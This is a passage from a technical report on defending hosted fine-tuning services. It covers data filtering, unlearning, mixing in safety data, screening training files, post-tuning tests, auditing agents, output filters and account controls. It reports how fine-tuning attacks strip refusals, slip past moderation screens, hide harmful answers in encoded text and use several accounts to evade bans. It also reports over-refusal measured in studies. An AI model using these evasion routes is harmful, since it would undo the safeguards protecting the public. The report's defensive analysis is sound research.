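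The team then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, leaving out the life sciences. The scores below are for the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on the WMDP biology questions.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone, tuned separately | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, fine-tuned after removing the copies | 32.4% | 63.0% |
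| REX, fine-tuned with the copies in place, then removed | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Removing the copies without the final RMU step had left the model at 62.9%. Harmless fine-tuning brought the stripped model back to almost exactly that level, which suggests that it undid the RMU suppression but not the removal of the copies. Much of the biology knowledge was apparently still in the other weights.

The stronger result, 42.8%, requires someone to keep the copies and control the fine-tuning run, which a host could do. REX also uses public training data, so by the definition used here it does not require control of base-model training. But it is a weaker defense than filtering, since even harmless fine-tuning brought back some of the knowledge, and Jin and colleagues report no test with dangerous biology in the fine-tuning data. REX also lowered this model's MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2% before fine-tuning.

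### Inference, overlap and harms that need no expertise

A capable model might infer the knowledge its developer filtered out of the training data. Casper and colleagues point to research in which language models inferred general facts from scattered hints in their training data. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from Thinking Machines, a company that both publishes models and hosts fine-tuning, acknowledges this risk but gives a reason it may be smaller in biology. Much of the important knowledge in that field consists of specific experimental findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, and a model learns those from documents rather than from general reasoning. The results from Roland and colleagues fit this view, although predicting text is a much easier test of filtering than asking a strong reasoning model to fill the gaps.

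The reply is less convincing for hacking. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. No document in the corpus could have described those vulnerabilities, so removing documents about known attacks would probably not have prevented the model from finding them.

Dangerous and ordinary knowledge also overlap. Casper and colleagues say it is still uncertain whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive security work. Biology has the same problem to a lesser degree. In the REX experiments, biology and health subjects made up 15% of MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the lost accuracy.

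More precise filtering can reduce this drawback. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens suppresses unwanted abilities as well as removing whole documents does, and does less damage to useful ones. A company that serves the model can also give vetted researchers the knowledge it withholds from everyone else, by switching on a GRAM module or, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, by connecting a filtered model to a restricted database. The second option relies on filtered models' ability to learn from the prompt.

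Filtering does little to prevent harms that need no special knowledge, such as threatening messages and scam emails. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had pretrained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, filtering can't prevent the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues demonstrated in 2023. It can only reduce how much dangerous knowledge a model without refusals can provide in a few technical fields.

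### Who can filter and who inherits the result

An open-weight developer can filter a pretraining corpus just as well as a closed-model vendor can. OpenAI, which has released both kinds of model, said it reused existing filters to remove hazardous biology from the pretraining data for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, as quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). However, Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss.

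The open-weight developer also has more reason to filter. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can open a closed model later but can't close one it has released. The closed-model vendor has an advantage with removable modules, though, because it can keep them and switch them on for approved customers. An open-weight developer has to delete them before release or give them to everyone, unless it also runs its own service.

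A host has this defense only if the base model's developer built it in during pretraining, but the protection lasts even after a customer downloads the tuned weights. The host can add circuit breaking as a second defense, since that requires only further training. Connecting the model to a search tool can weaken the protection.

Choosing filtered models is difficult because developers disclose so little. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering, but none said precisely what it had removed or how it had checked the result. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. A host can test each model on the WMDP questions, but a low score might mean only that the knowledge was suppressed and that a short fine-tuning run would restore it. To rule this out, the host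 would have to fine-tune the model on harmless text and test it again.

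## Adding safety data to a customer's tuning run

Fine-tuning on ordinary customer data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, and filtering the pretraining corpus does little to prevent this. The simplest remedy is to add examples of refusals to the customer's training file.

Providers cannot easily predict which tuning jobs need added safety data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that all 21 of its LoRA runs on Alpaca, across seven chat models, weakened refusals. Compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Data for narrow tasks, such as math problems, mostly left refusals intact, but one model became 23 to 35 points more compliant after training on grade-school math. Runs that differed only in random seed varied by as much as 26 points.

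### The combined loss

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, write the objective of a mixed run as the sum of two ordinary cross-entropy losses:

total loss = L_customer + λ L_safety, where λ = r / (1 − r)

L_customer is the average loss on the customer's examples, L_safety is the average loss on harmful requests paired with safe answers, and r is the share of safety examples in the mix. If r is 10%, λ is about 0.11. The training software needs no changes, because shuffling the two sets together has the same effect as weighting the losses.

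Safety examples can matter even at a weight of 0.11 because their effect on training grows as refusals weaken. If the model gives probability p to the first word of a refusal, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for that word has size 1 − p. This is 0.01 when p is 0.99, and 50 times larger if the customer's examples push p down to 0.5. The safety examples therefore interfere little with a run that doesn't weaken refusals.

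Harmless customer data contains few harmful requests, so it weakens refusals only indirectly. An attacker's file pairs such requests with answers that comply, which directly contradicts the safety examples. If the model can't tell the attacker's requests from those in the safety data, long training moves the probability of refusing toward a simple ratio:

p(refusal) → s / (s + h)

Here s is the number of safety examples and h is the number of harmful ones. With 50 safety examples, the ratio is 100% if there are no harmful examples and about 9% if there are 500. Real runs stop before reaching this limit, and models can distinguish some requests from others. Still, the calculation explains why mixing is better suited to accidents than to attacks, unless the provider's screening removes most of the harmful examples first.

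### How many examples a run needs

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that later work on mixing usually cites. They took 2,000 hostile questions from a public Anthropic dataset, rewrote them as instructions and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe replies, most of them refusals. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca and trained LoRA adapters for three models on the mixed data.

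Without safety data, the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Average harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large reduction. Scores on standard ability tests barely changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 77.2% with no safety data and 77.1% with 2,000 safety examples.

The added safety data also made the model refuse safe requests needlessly. The researchers tried 50 safe prompts from XSTest, such as a question about killing weeds, that superficially resemble dangerous ones. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of them.

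The runs started from pretrained checkpoints, so these models had no safety training to lose. The experiment measures how many examples it takes to teach refusals, which may be more than it takes to preserve them. Bianchi and colleagues also tested only direct requests, without jailbreak prompts, and did not find out whether larger models need more examples.

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to a customer's tuning run. They tuned each of three safety-trained chat models on seven tasks, including math, medical questions and translation. The training data had one safety example for every 100 task examples, so a typical run included between 70 and 100 safety examples. The attack success rate below is the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer, averaged across three test sets and all seven tasks.

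| Safety data | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Random examples from Aegis | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Random examples from BeaverTails | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| Selected examples from Aegis | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |
| Selected examples from BeaverTails | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |

Random examples from Aegis, another public safety dataset, helped all three models, but random examples from BeaverTails did serious damage. About 100 BeaverTails examples raised Llama-3's attack success rate from 16.5% to 79.2% when the task was WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. A provider that added this data without testing the result would have made its customers' models far more dangerous than if it had added nothing.

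### Choosing the examples

Zhang and colleagues blame noisy examples in BeaverTails. Part of the problem is probably that an answer can be labeled "safe" without being a refusal. If safety depends mainly on the first few words of a response, an answer that begins by engaging with a harmful request teaches the model the wrong way to start, even if the rest is harmless. The results fit this explanation. Choosing the longest answers from Aegis instead of random ones raised Llama-3's attack success rate from 7.5% to 53.7%. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) compared four kinds of safety example, adding 50 of one kind at a time, and found that refusals of harmful instructions gave the strongest signal.

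Refusals that the model would already have given add little, because their loss is already low. The selection method in *DataRx* therefore looks for requests that the model handles badly. It first averages the model's internal signals over 100 refusals and over 100 harmful answers, which gives a "refusal center" and a "compliance center" at each layer. Any request and response then receives a score:

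R = average over layers of [ cos(signal, refusal center) − cos(signal, compliance center) ]

For each candidate example, the method calculates R for the dataset's safe answer and for the model's own answer. It keeps the examples with the largest gap between the two values. This requires access to the model's internal signals but not to its original training data, so a host can use it on any open-weight model.

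The wording of the safety examples also matters. Bianchi and colleagues found that training on harmful questions protected the model less well against harmful instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier method that rewrites safety examples in the format of the customer's task. With BeaverTails, the method cut the attack success rate on Llama-3 from 59.2% to 20.5%, which was only as low as it would have been with no safety data.

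Fang and colleagues found that safety examples worked well when they made up 10% of the training mix but lost some of their benefit at 30%. After training on grade-school math, Llama-3's rate of harmful answers on one difficult test was 0.9% with 10% safety data and 8.1% with 30%. The researchers suspect that too much added data shifts the model away from its original behavior.

### Amazon Nova Forge

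Amazon describes in unusual detail how it mixes training data. Its Nova Forge service lets customers customize Nova, its family of closed models. *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge*, the launch post from Amazon's cloud division AWS, says customers can blend their data with Amazon's at every stage of training. It claims that this helps preserve the model's general skills and "safety benefits".

AWS's *Supervised Fine-Tuning* guide for the service includes a sample recipe for Nova 1.0 text models that takes half its data from the customer and half from Amazon. Amazon's half has ten categories. Conversation is the largest, at 51% of that half, while responsible AI, which covers safety, makes up 1%. Safety data is therefore 0.5% of the whole mix, or 50 examples in 10,000.

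Among the other recipes, the one for Nova 2.0 text models has a safety share of 0.75% of the whole mix, including a category of safety examples with written reasoning. The share is 1.5% for Nova 1.0 models that handle images and video as well as text. The Nova 2.0 recipe for such models has no separate safety category, though other categories may contain some safety examples.

| Mix | Safety examples per 100 customer examples | Share of the whole mix | Harmful answers |
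|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues, smallest amount | 0.5 | 0.5% | Begin to fall |
| Amazon's Nova 1.0 text recipe | 1 | 0.5% | No result given |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 1% | Fall or rise, depending on the dataset |
| Bianchi and colleagues, for a large reduction | 2.5 to 5 | 2.4% to 4.8% | Fall substantially |
| Fang and colleagues | 11 | 10% | Fall in all four models with self-generated data |

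Amazon's share of safety data is at the low end of what researchers have tested. It could still be enough. Zhang and colleagues got good results with the same ratio of safety data to customer data when the examples were good, and Amazon can choose examples that suit its own models. But almost half of Amazon's mix is general data, which may dilute the effect. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) combined 4,000 safety examples with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones and found that more general data protected the model's abilities but reduced the gain in safety.

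Amazon's published test concerns general ability, so it doesn't settle the question. In AWS's *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (2026), a team tuned all of Nova 2 Lite's weights on 14,511 customer comments, which the model had to sort into 1,420 categories. The F1 score combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels it found.

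| Training data | F1 score on the customer's task | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.39 | 75% |
| Customer data only | 0.55 | 47% |
| 75% customer data, 25% Amazon data | 0.50 | 74% |

Mixing restored nearly all the lost general ability but reduced the improvement on the customer's task by about a third. AWS reports no test of how the model responds to harmful requests and does not give the share of safety data in the mix. A model can recover its general knowledge without recovering its refusals, so the MMLU result is not evidence of safety.

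### Who sets the shares

Nova Forge customers decide how much of Amazon's data to use and from which categories. The example in AWS's programming guide *Nova Data Mixing* combines 70% customer data with code and math and includes no safety category. In its supervised fine-tuning guide, AWS advises customers who care only about their own task to skip mixing and start from the final, safety-trained model.

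For customers who also want good general performance, the guide instead recommends mixing and starting from an earlier checkpoint, saved before Amazon trains Nova to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Any safety data in the mix then has to teach refusals from scratch, as in the experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, where harmful answers only began to decrease when safety data made up 0.5% of the mix. A customer who copied the sample shares into such a run might end up with a much less cautious model than the finished Nova.

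A hostile customer could set the safety share to zero. In Nova Forge, mixing is a tool for customers who want to keep a model's safe behavior. For those who don't, Amazon relies on other controls, including moderating the model's responses while it serves the model. A vendor could require a minimum share, but so could a host that runs the training software.

### Whether the original alignment data matters

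A closed-model vendor can mix in the examples it used to align the model, but a host usually has to find a substitute. The BeaverTails results show that public data can be a poor substitute, so having the original data might be an advantage.

Fang and colleagues tested this by tuning four chat models on five tasks. Safety data made up 10% of each mix, and they compared several sources for it. Only one of the four models, OLMo2, has public alignment data. The table gives the average share of harmful answers.

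| Model | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | Original data | Self-generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.60% | 0.50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | Not public | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | Not public | 10.70% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | Not public | 13.68% |

For OLMo2, the original data was much better than either public dataset, both of which made the model worse. But data that the model had generated itself worked just as well as the original. The method has four steps:

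1. The provider prompts the chat model to write requests on safety topics.
2. It discards requests that are garbled, repetitive or off topic.
3. The model answers the remaining requests, and a second model flags unsafe answers, which the provider replaces with safe ones.
4. The provider mixes corrected examples with ones the model already handled safely, in equal numbers if it has enough of each.

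Fang and colleagues describe the result as a proxy for the original alignment data. On a standard measure of text similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, the self-generated responses scored 0.65 against OLMo2's original data, while three public datasets averaged 0.24. However, most of the benefit for Llama-3 came from correcting unsafe answers. Raw self-generated data reduced its rate of harmful answers only from 6.3% to 5.9%. Discarding the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 5.0%, while correcting them lowered it to 0.6%. Corrected examples of a model's mistakes may therefore be more useful than a close copy of its original alignment data.

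The direct comparison covers only one model, with 7 billion weights, and harmless tuning had barely damaged that model's safety. The gap between 0.60% and 0.50% is too small to rank the two sources. A vendor with a large model and years of carefully written alignment data could have an advantage that would not show up in this experiment.

The evidence so far suggests that a host loses little by lacking the original data if it makes or selects its own examples carefully. It needs only the released model and a second model to check the answers. It could prepare the data once for each model in its catalog and reuse it for every customer. If it kept all the customer's examples and added enough safety data to make up 10% of the total, each run would have about 11% more examples.

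AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs* advertises tuning for Amazon's own Nova models and for open-weight models from other developers, such as Gemma and Qwen, but it describes blending with Amazon's curated data only for Nova. Amazon could offer self-generated safety data for the other models too, since the method doesn't depend on who trained them.

### Harm that general safety data misses

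Refusals are only part of safe behavior, and mixing in safety examples protects mainly the behavior they cover. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) tuned four small open models on advice that was sensible in one setting and harmful in another. One training set contained advice encouraging researchers to share and preserve their data. Models trained on it began giving similar advice about app users' private data. The share of harmful answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

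The team then added up to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 training examples, but this did not reliably reduce the problem. Adding good answers to privacy questions did, but a provider would have to know in advance that a file about research data might affect privacy advice. Filters would probably pass the file, since every answer in it is appropriate for its question. Most general safety tests would also miss the damage.

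A vendor's original data might help here, because a broad alignment set could include privacy questions by chance. Bakman and colleagues used only public safety data, so their results don't rule this out.

### Why customers might object

A customer who uploads a file of support conversations might not expect the model to be trained on other examples that nobody mentioned. Added safety data could also make the model less useful to some customers. Reddit, for example, uses Nova Forge for content moderation, and a model that has learned to avoid offensive posts could be worse at reading and classifying them. Amazon lets approved customers relax some of its moderation settings and suggests that they adjust the share of safety data to match.

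Mixing in safety data can also reduce accuracy on the customer's own task. In experiments by Fang and colleagues, accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point. But Mistral's accuracy on WinoGrande fell from 82.4% to 73.1% with self-generated safety data, a drop that a customer would notice. With Aegis, it fell only to 80.8%.

Needless refusals are easier to prevent, because the provider can add examples of helpful answers to innocent requests that sound dangerous. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes the safety training of a small Brazilian Portuguese model. Its developers raised the number of harmful seed requests from 50 to 465 without adding more general data, and needless refusals nearly doubled. Restoring the original proportion of general data fixed most of the problem. The model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis until the developers added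 more examples of good answers to such requests. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) reports a good balance with 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples meant to prevent needless refusals.

A provider could answer the remaining objections by adding safety data by default, telling customers what that data is, and allowing exceptions for customers such as moderation teams. This would protect most customers who would otherwise damage a model by accident, since few of them would have a reason to opt out.

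### Models with public alignment data

With a fully open model, the vendor has no data advantage over a host. A host of OLMo2, for example, can mix in the same safety examples that the developer used, or study them to find subjects that the original safety training covered poorly.

Publishing the developer's alignment data could also help attackers, because safety training is more fragile when its examples resemble the customer's data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that this remained true when the researchers added other defenses during tuning. An attacker with the alignment data could search for a harmless-looking file that resembles it. A host could run the same search first and measure how much safety the model loses when tuned on those files with safety data mixed in.

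## Data checks, settings, output filters and account controls

A provider can also defend a tuning service by screening the training file, limiting the settings, testing the tuned model, filtering prompts and responses, and deciding who may have an account. These defenses don't change the base model or add examples to the customer's data. A host can in principle use them just as well as a closed-model vendor, because none of them depends on having trained the base model.

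### Screening the training file

Providers usually screen fine-tuning data with a moderation model, a classifier that scores each example for categories such as violence or hate. They reject the file if the scores are too high or too many examples fail.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a check of this kind for GPT-4o and other GPT-4 models. Before training starts, Microsoft checks the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer gets a message naming the categories and is not charged. OpenAI's rejection message, which a customer quotes in *Fine-tuning blocked*, is vaguer and gives two possible reasons: the file contains too many examples that break OpenAI's usage policies, or it is meant to produce a model whose outputs would break them.

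Researchers have got harmful training data past closed-model vendors' screens. Stanford HAI reported this in 2024, and *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) confirmed it for newer models. Screening also misses most accidental damage, because the everyday instructions that weaken refusals contain nothing for a classifier to flag.

A stricter screen would reject many honest customers. When Egler and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on HelpSteer, a public collection of ordinary requests and answers, it flagged 10.75% of the examples, including a passage about why people fear death. At that rate, a harmless file of 10,000 examples would produce more than 1,000 flags, while ten harmful examples can be enough to undo a model's safety training. A provider that looks only at the share of flagged examples can't set a threshold that accepts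 the harmless file and reliably catches a file containing ten harmful examples.

The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* had checked the file with OpenAI's public moderation model at a very strict threshold and found nothing. The customer had also used the same file to train GPT-3.5 without problems, but OpenAI rejected it for GPT-4.1 mini. Another customer complained of spending time and money on a dataset that OpenAI blocked a month later. A more detailed explanation of the rejection would help such customers fix their files, but would also help attackers.

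Screening requires the provider to read data that may be confidential. Microsoft limits this problem by running its checks in a private workspace in the customer's region and storing only the verdict. A host such as Fireworks AI could do the same. Its *Secure Training* describes a managed service that can read a dataset directly from the customer's cloud storage without keeping a copy, and a classifier could scan the examples as they arrive.

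### Limiting the settings

A provider can cap the number of update steps and the learning rate, and restrict which weights a customer may train. These caps are most useful with a hardened model, because they can stop an attack before fine-tuning removes the hardening.

Restricting customers to adapters is a milder limit and mainly makes small runs safer. Fireworks AI separates adapters from full fine-tuning for commercial reasons. According to its *Own your intelligence*, customers can start training adapters on shared machines within minutes, while training all the weights requires dedicated GPUs and a consultation with staff. Staff could use that consultation to ask what the customer plans to do.

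Honest customers with large jobs would need exceptions to any cap. OpenAI lets customers start a new job from a model they tuned earlier, so any cap it set would have to cover the whole chain of jobs.

### Testing the tuned model

After fine-tuning, the provider sends the tuned model a set of prompts, grades the answers and withholds the model if too many are harmful. This test measures the effect of training on the model, so it can detect weakened refusals even when the training file looked harmless.

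OpenAI tests tuned models in 13 categories, which include threats, instructions for self-harm, sexual content involving minors and advice on illegal acts. Each category has its own pass threshold. If a model fails, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model, as it does when testing the original models, and grades the answers in the same four categories it uses for training data. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have permission to loosen the filters on their own deployed models. Microsoft doesn't charge for a run that fails this test.

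These tests find only the harms that their prompts elicit. None of Microsoft's four categories is specifically for help with hacking or other crimes, whereas OpenAI has a category for illicit advice. A tuned model may also behave well on ordinary prompts and badly on prompts that resemble its training data. When Egler and colleagues gave several attacked models a standard set of 330 harmful requests, the models looked relatively safe. The same models gave many harmful answers when the researchers adapted the requests to the attack.

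Safety evaluations can also raise false alarms. *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* describes a customer's model that failed on data that had passed before. According to a reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, so the fault was probably in OpenAI's system. But a repeat run can also produce a less safe model from the same data, since the effect of harmless tuning varies with the random seed. A provider could retest a model that narrowly fails before rejecting the job.

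### An auditing agent

Egler and colleagues tried to overcome the limits of file screening and fixed tests by assigning the audit to an agent, a language model that can use tools and decide what to do next. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions but no special training. It could access the customer's training file, the original model and the tuned model.

The agent could read individual examples, ask for a summary of the whole file, send the same prompt to the original and fine-tuned models, run the 330 harmful requests and execute code. It could also adapt the requests to a pattern it noticed in the training data. In a typical audit, the agent read a few training examples, formed a theory of what they might teach and tested it on both models. If the original model refused a request and the fine-tuned one complied, fine-tuning had probably caused the change. At the end,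 the agent gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, using eight attacks from earlier research. They also made five harmless fine-tuned models, two with general instructions and the other three with data on proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. With each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of attacked models and 100 of harmless ones.

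The provider chooses the score at which it treats a job as an attack. A higher cutoff produces fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. The table shows the share of audits of attacked models that the agent flagged at three false-alarm rates.

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
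| Training examples only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training examples and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus adapted harmful requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus a summary of the file | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus code (all tools) | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The main result is that the agent, with all tools, reached a 56.2% detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. It caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. But there were only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% rate means a single false alarm. Detection with all tools drops to 6.2% if no false alarms are allowed. At the 1% rate, it drops to 4.2% without the ability to run code. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the last three rows are almost the same. The large differences at the stricter cutoffs may therefore depend more on a few unusual scores than on the tools.

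Combining audits gave a steadier result. In a second design, ten agents examined each job, but they could only read the training examples and question both models. Another agent then reviewed their reports and investigated further. This design caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% is a problem for a large service, because most jobs are honest. Suppose that one job in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 jobs, an auditor with the main result's error rates would flag about 56 of the 100 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless jobs:

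share of flagged jobs that are attacks = 56 / (56 + 999) ≈ 5%

A provider that banned every flagged customer would mostly ban honest ones, so it would do better to use the score to choose which jobs a person should review.

There were good reasons for some of the false alarms. The model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, and training on Alpaca, one of the two sets of general instructions, is known to weaken safeguards. Egler and colleagues counted these jobs as harmless because nobody had intended an attack, but a provider that also wants to find accidental damage would find the warnings useful. Other alarms were less useful, such as the high scores the agent gave the protein model because it thought the data taught false medical information.

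A basic audit, which used training examples and questions to both models, took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average tuning job cost $120. But this version caught only 20.3% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. At the same price per audit, the ten-agent design would cost at least $10, which is still less than a tenth of the cost of the average job.

A host can run these audits as well as a vendor can. The agent needs the training file and query access to both models, but not the original alignment data or the weights. The code is public, and one of its developers, John Schulman, works at Thinking Machines Lab, which itself hosts fine-tuning. Egler and colleagues expect that examining the model's internals would improve detection, and a company hosting an open-weight model could do that too.

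A host still needs an auditor model that is capable and won't refuse the task. OpenAI's o3 did slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 4 in the basic setup, and the open-weight Qwen 2.5 72B was much worse at drawing out harmful behavior. The researchers did not use the stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse some of the material. All of these models are now old, and current ones might do better.

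The method also assumes that the original model is safe. That is reasonable for a model from the provider's own catalog, but Together AI lets customers bring models from a public repository. If such a model is already harmful, comparing it with the tuned version may show no change. The provider would have to test the original model separately or compare both versions with a model it trusts.

Attackers might also write training data that the agent can't interpret or that misleads it. The researchers tried to distract the agent and failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker could succeed.

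### Filtering prompts and responses

Once the tuned model is in use, the provider can run a separate classifier on each prompt and response and block harmful ones. A customer's tuning can't weaken this filter because it changes the model's weights, not the classifier's. Even a model that no longer refuses any request can be fairly safe with a good filter.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* points developers to a free moderation tool and mentions other classifiers and cybersecurity checks that OpenAI runs itself. A host doesn't need to train a filter from scratch. Thinking Machines notes that OpenAI has published gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open-weight models that classify text according to a written policy.

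A filter can't detect harm in a response it can't decode, and some of the attacked models in Egler and colleagues' tests gave harmful answers in encoded form. A harmful project may also consist of requests that look harmless individually. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions.

To notice such patterns, a provider normally has to keep a record of what customers do. But many business customers want zero data retention, in which the provider deletes prompts and responses as soon as it has processed them. OpenAI's safety checks for these customers have looked at each interaction separately. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to protect against risks that span multiple interactions while preserving zero data retention.

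Providers differ in how easily customers can avoid having their data stored. OpenAI keeps logs to look for abuse and requires customers to get approval before it leaves their content out. Approved customers become responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies. Together AI lets customers turn on zero retention in their settings. Fireworks AI makes zero retention the default for open models and records only metadata, such as the number of tokens in a request. However, one of its interfaces stores conversations for up to 30 days unless the customer opts out.

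Under zero retention, a host can still filter each request while it is in memory, but it can't go back through a customer's history after something looks suspicious. Fireworks and Together could both adopt OpenAI's approval rule, though they would lose a selling point with customers who care about privacy.

Filters can also interfere with legitimate work such as content moderation, so a provider may have to relax them for some customers, as Amazon does in Nova Forge.

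### Vetting and suspending accounts

A provider can vet customers before letting them fine-tune models and revoke their access if they break the rules. OpenAI's decision to close its fine-tuning service to new users is an extreme case, since it keeps out new legitimate customers as well as new attackers.

Thinking Machines cites account control as a reason for hosted tuning. It describes a tuning service as a stage between selling access to a model's outputs and publishing its weights. Customers can adapt the model, while the provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. Thinking Machines also suggests giving vetted security researchers access to tuning to build defenses.

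The hosts' contracts give them broad powers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allows the company to review customers' use and data, by hand or automatically, but does not require it to. The company can suspend a customer immediately for breaking its acceptable use policy, creating a security risk or exposing someone to legal liability. Customers must provide accurate account information and may not hide their identity.

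Together AI may also monitor use, and it can suspend accounts to prevent a credible risk of harm. Fireworks prohibits uses that promote violence, hatred or harm, according to a clause quoted in *Acceptable Use Policy*, an entry on ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas' automated summary adds that Fireworks can suspend accounts without notice or a reason.

A right to suspend is useful only if the provider notices the abuse and the attacker can't easily return. Suppose that an audit catches each attempted attack with a probability of 56.2%, and that the provider bans the account whenever it does. An attacker who can open five accounts, and whose attempts are independent, gets at least one attack through with this probability:

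1 − 0.562⁵ ≈ 94%

With one account, the probability is 44%. Real attempts would not be independent, because some attacks are much easier to detect than others, but the calculation still shows why identity checks make every other control more effective. Identity checks also slow down honest customers and may exclude students or independent researchers who can't provide company documents. Fireworks, which advertises that customers can start within minutes, would have to give up some of that speed.

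Suspending an account has no effect on tuned weights the customer has already downloaded. Thinking Machines Lab normally gives departing customers 30 days to export their data and weights, but it does not promise this to customers whose contracts it ends for a breach.

### Tinker and other services with customer-written loops

Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's tuning service, lets the customer write a program that controls the run from their own computer. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* describes its four basic operations:

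1. The program sends training data, and Tinker's servers calculate the model's predictions and the gradients.
2. The program tells the servers to update the adapter.
3. It can ask the current version of the model to generate text.
4. It can save the current state and resume from it later.

The customer chooses the data, the training objective and the optimizer settings. This freedom is useful for research and for reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores for its own answers. It also affects each of the provider's controls differently.

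**Data screening** becomes harder because there may be no training file. Fireworks sells a Tinker-compatible service whose servers process batches of tokens and then discard them. Fireworks could convert each batch back into text and screen it, but it would have to keep a record of earlier batches to judge the data as a whole. An auditing agent would have the same problem, since it starts from a complete training file.

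Reading all the training text isn't enough to tell what the model is learning, because the training objective determines whether an update makes a given response more or less likely. According to Fireworks AI's *Introduction* to its service, when a customer uses a custom objective, the servers return the probability of each token, the customer's code calculates the loss, and the resulting gradients go back to the servers. This means Fireworks doesn't need to see the formula for the loss.

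**Tests of the tuned model** have no obvious place when the customer writes the training loop. In an ordinary job, the provider can finish testing before the customer sees any answers, but here the customer can query the model after any update. The provider could still test a version before the customer exports or deploys it, and could filter the text that the model generates during training.

**Limits on settings** are harder to get around. The customer chooses the learning rate, but the provider's servers run every update, so they can count the steps and reject a rate above the limit. Customers can't evade the limit just by multiplying the loss by a large number, because the Adam optimizer in Fireworks' examples largely cancels such scaling. The provider would also have to fix the optimizer's other settings.

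**Output filters and suspensions** work until the customer exports the weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Downloading Weights* explains how to download an adapter from Tinker with one command. The customer can then merge it into the public base model, using a formula that Thinking Machines Lab gives for each weight matrix:

W_merged = W_base + (B × A) × (alpha / rank)

Here B and A are the adapter's two thin matrices, rank is their shared dimension, and alpha is a scaling constant. The result is an ordinary model that runs on any compatible system, where Thinking Machines can't monitor it or switch it off.

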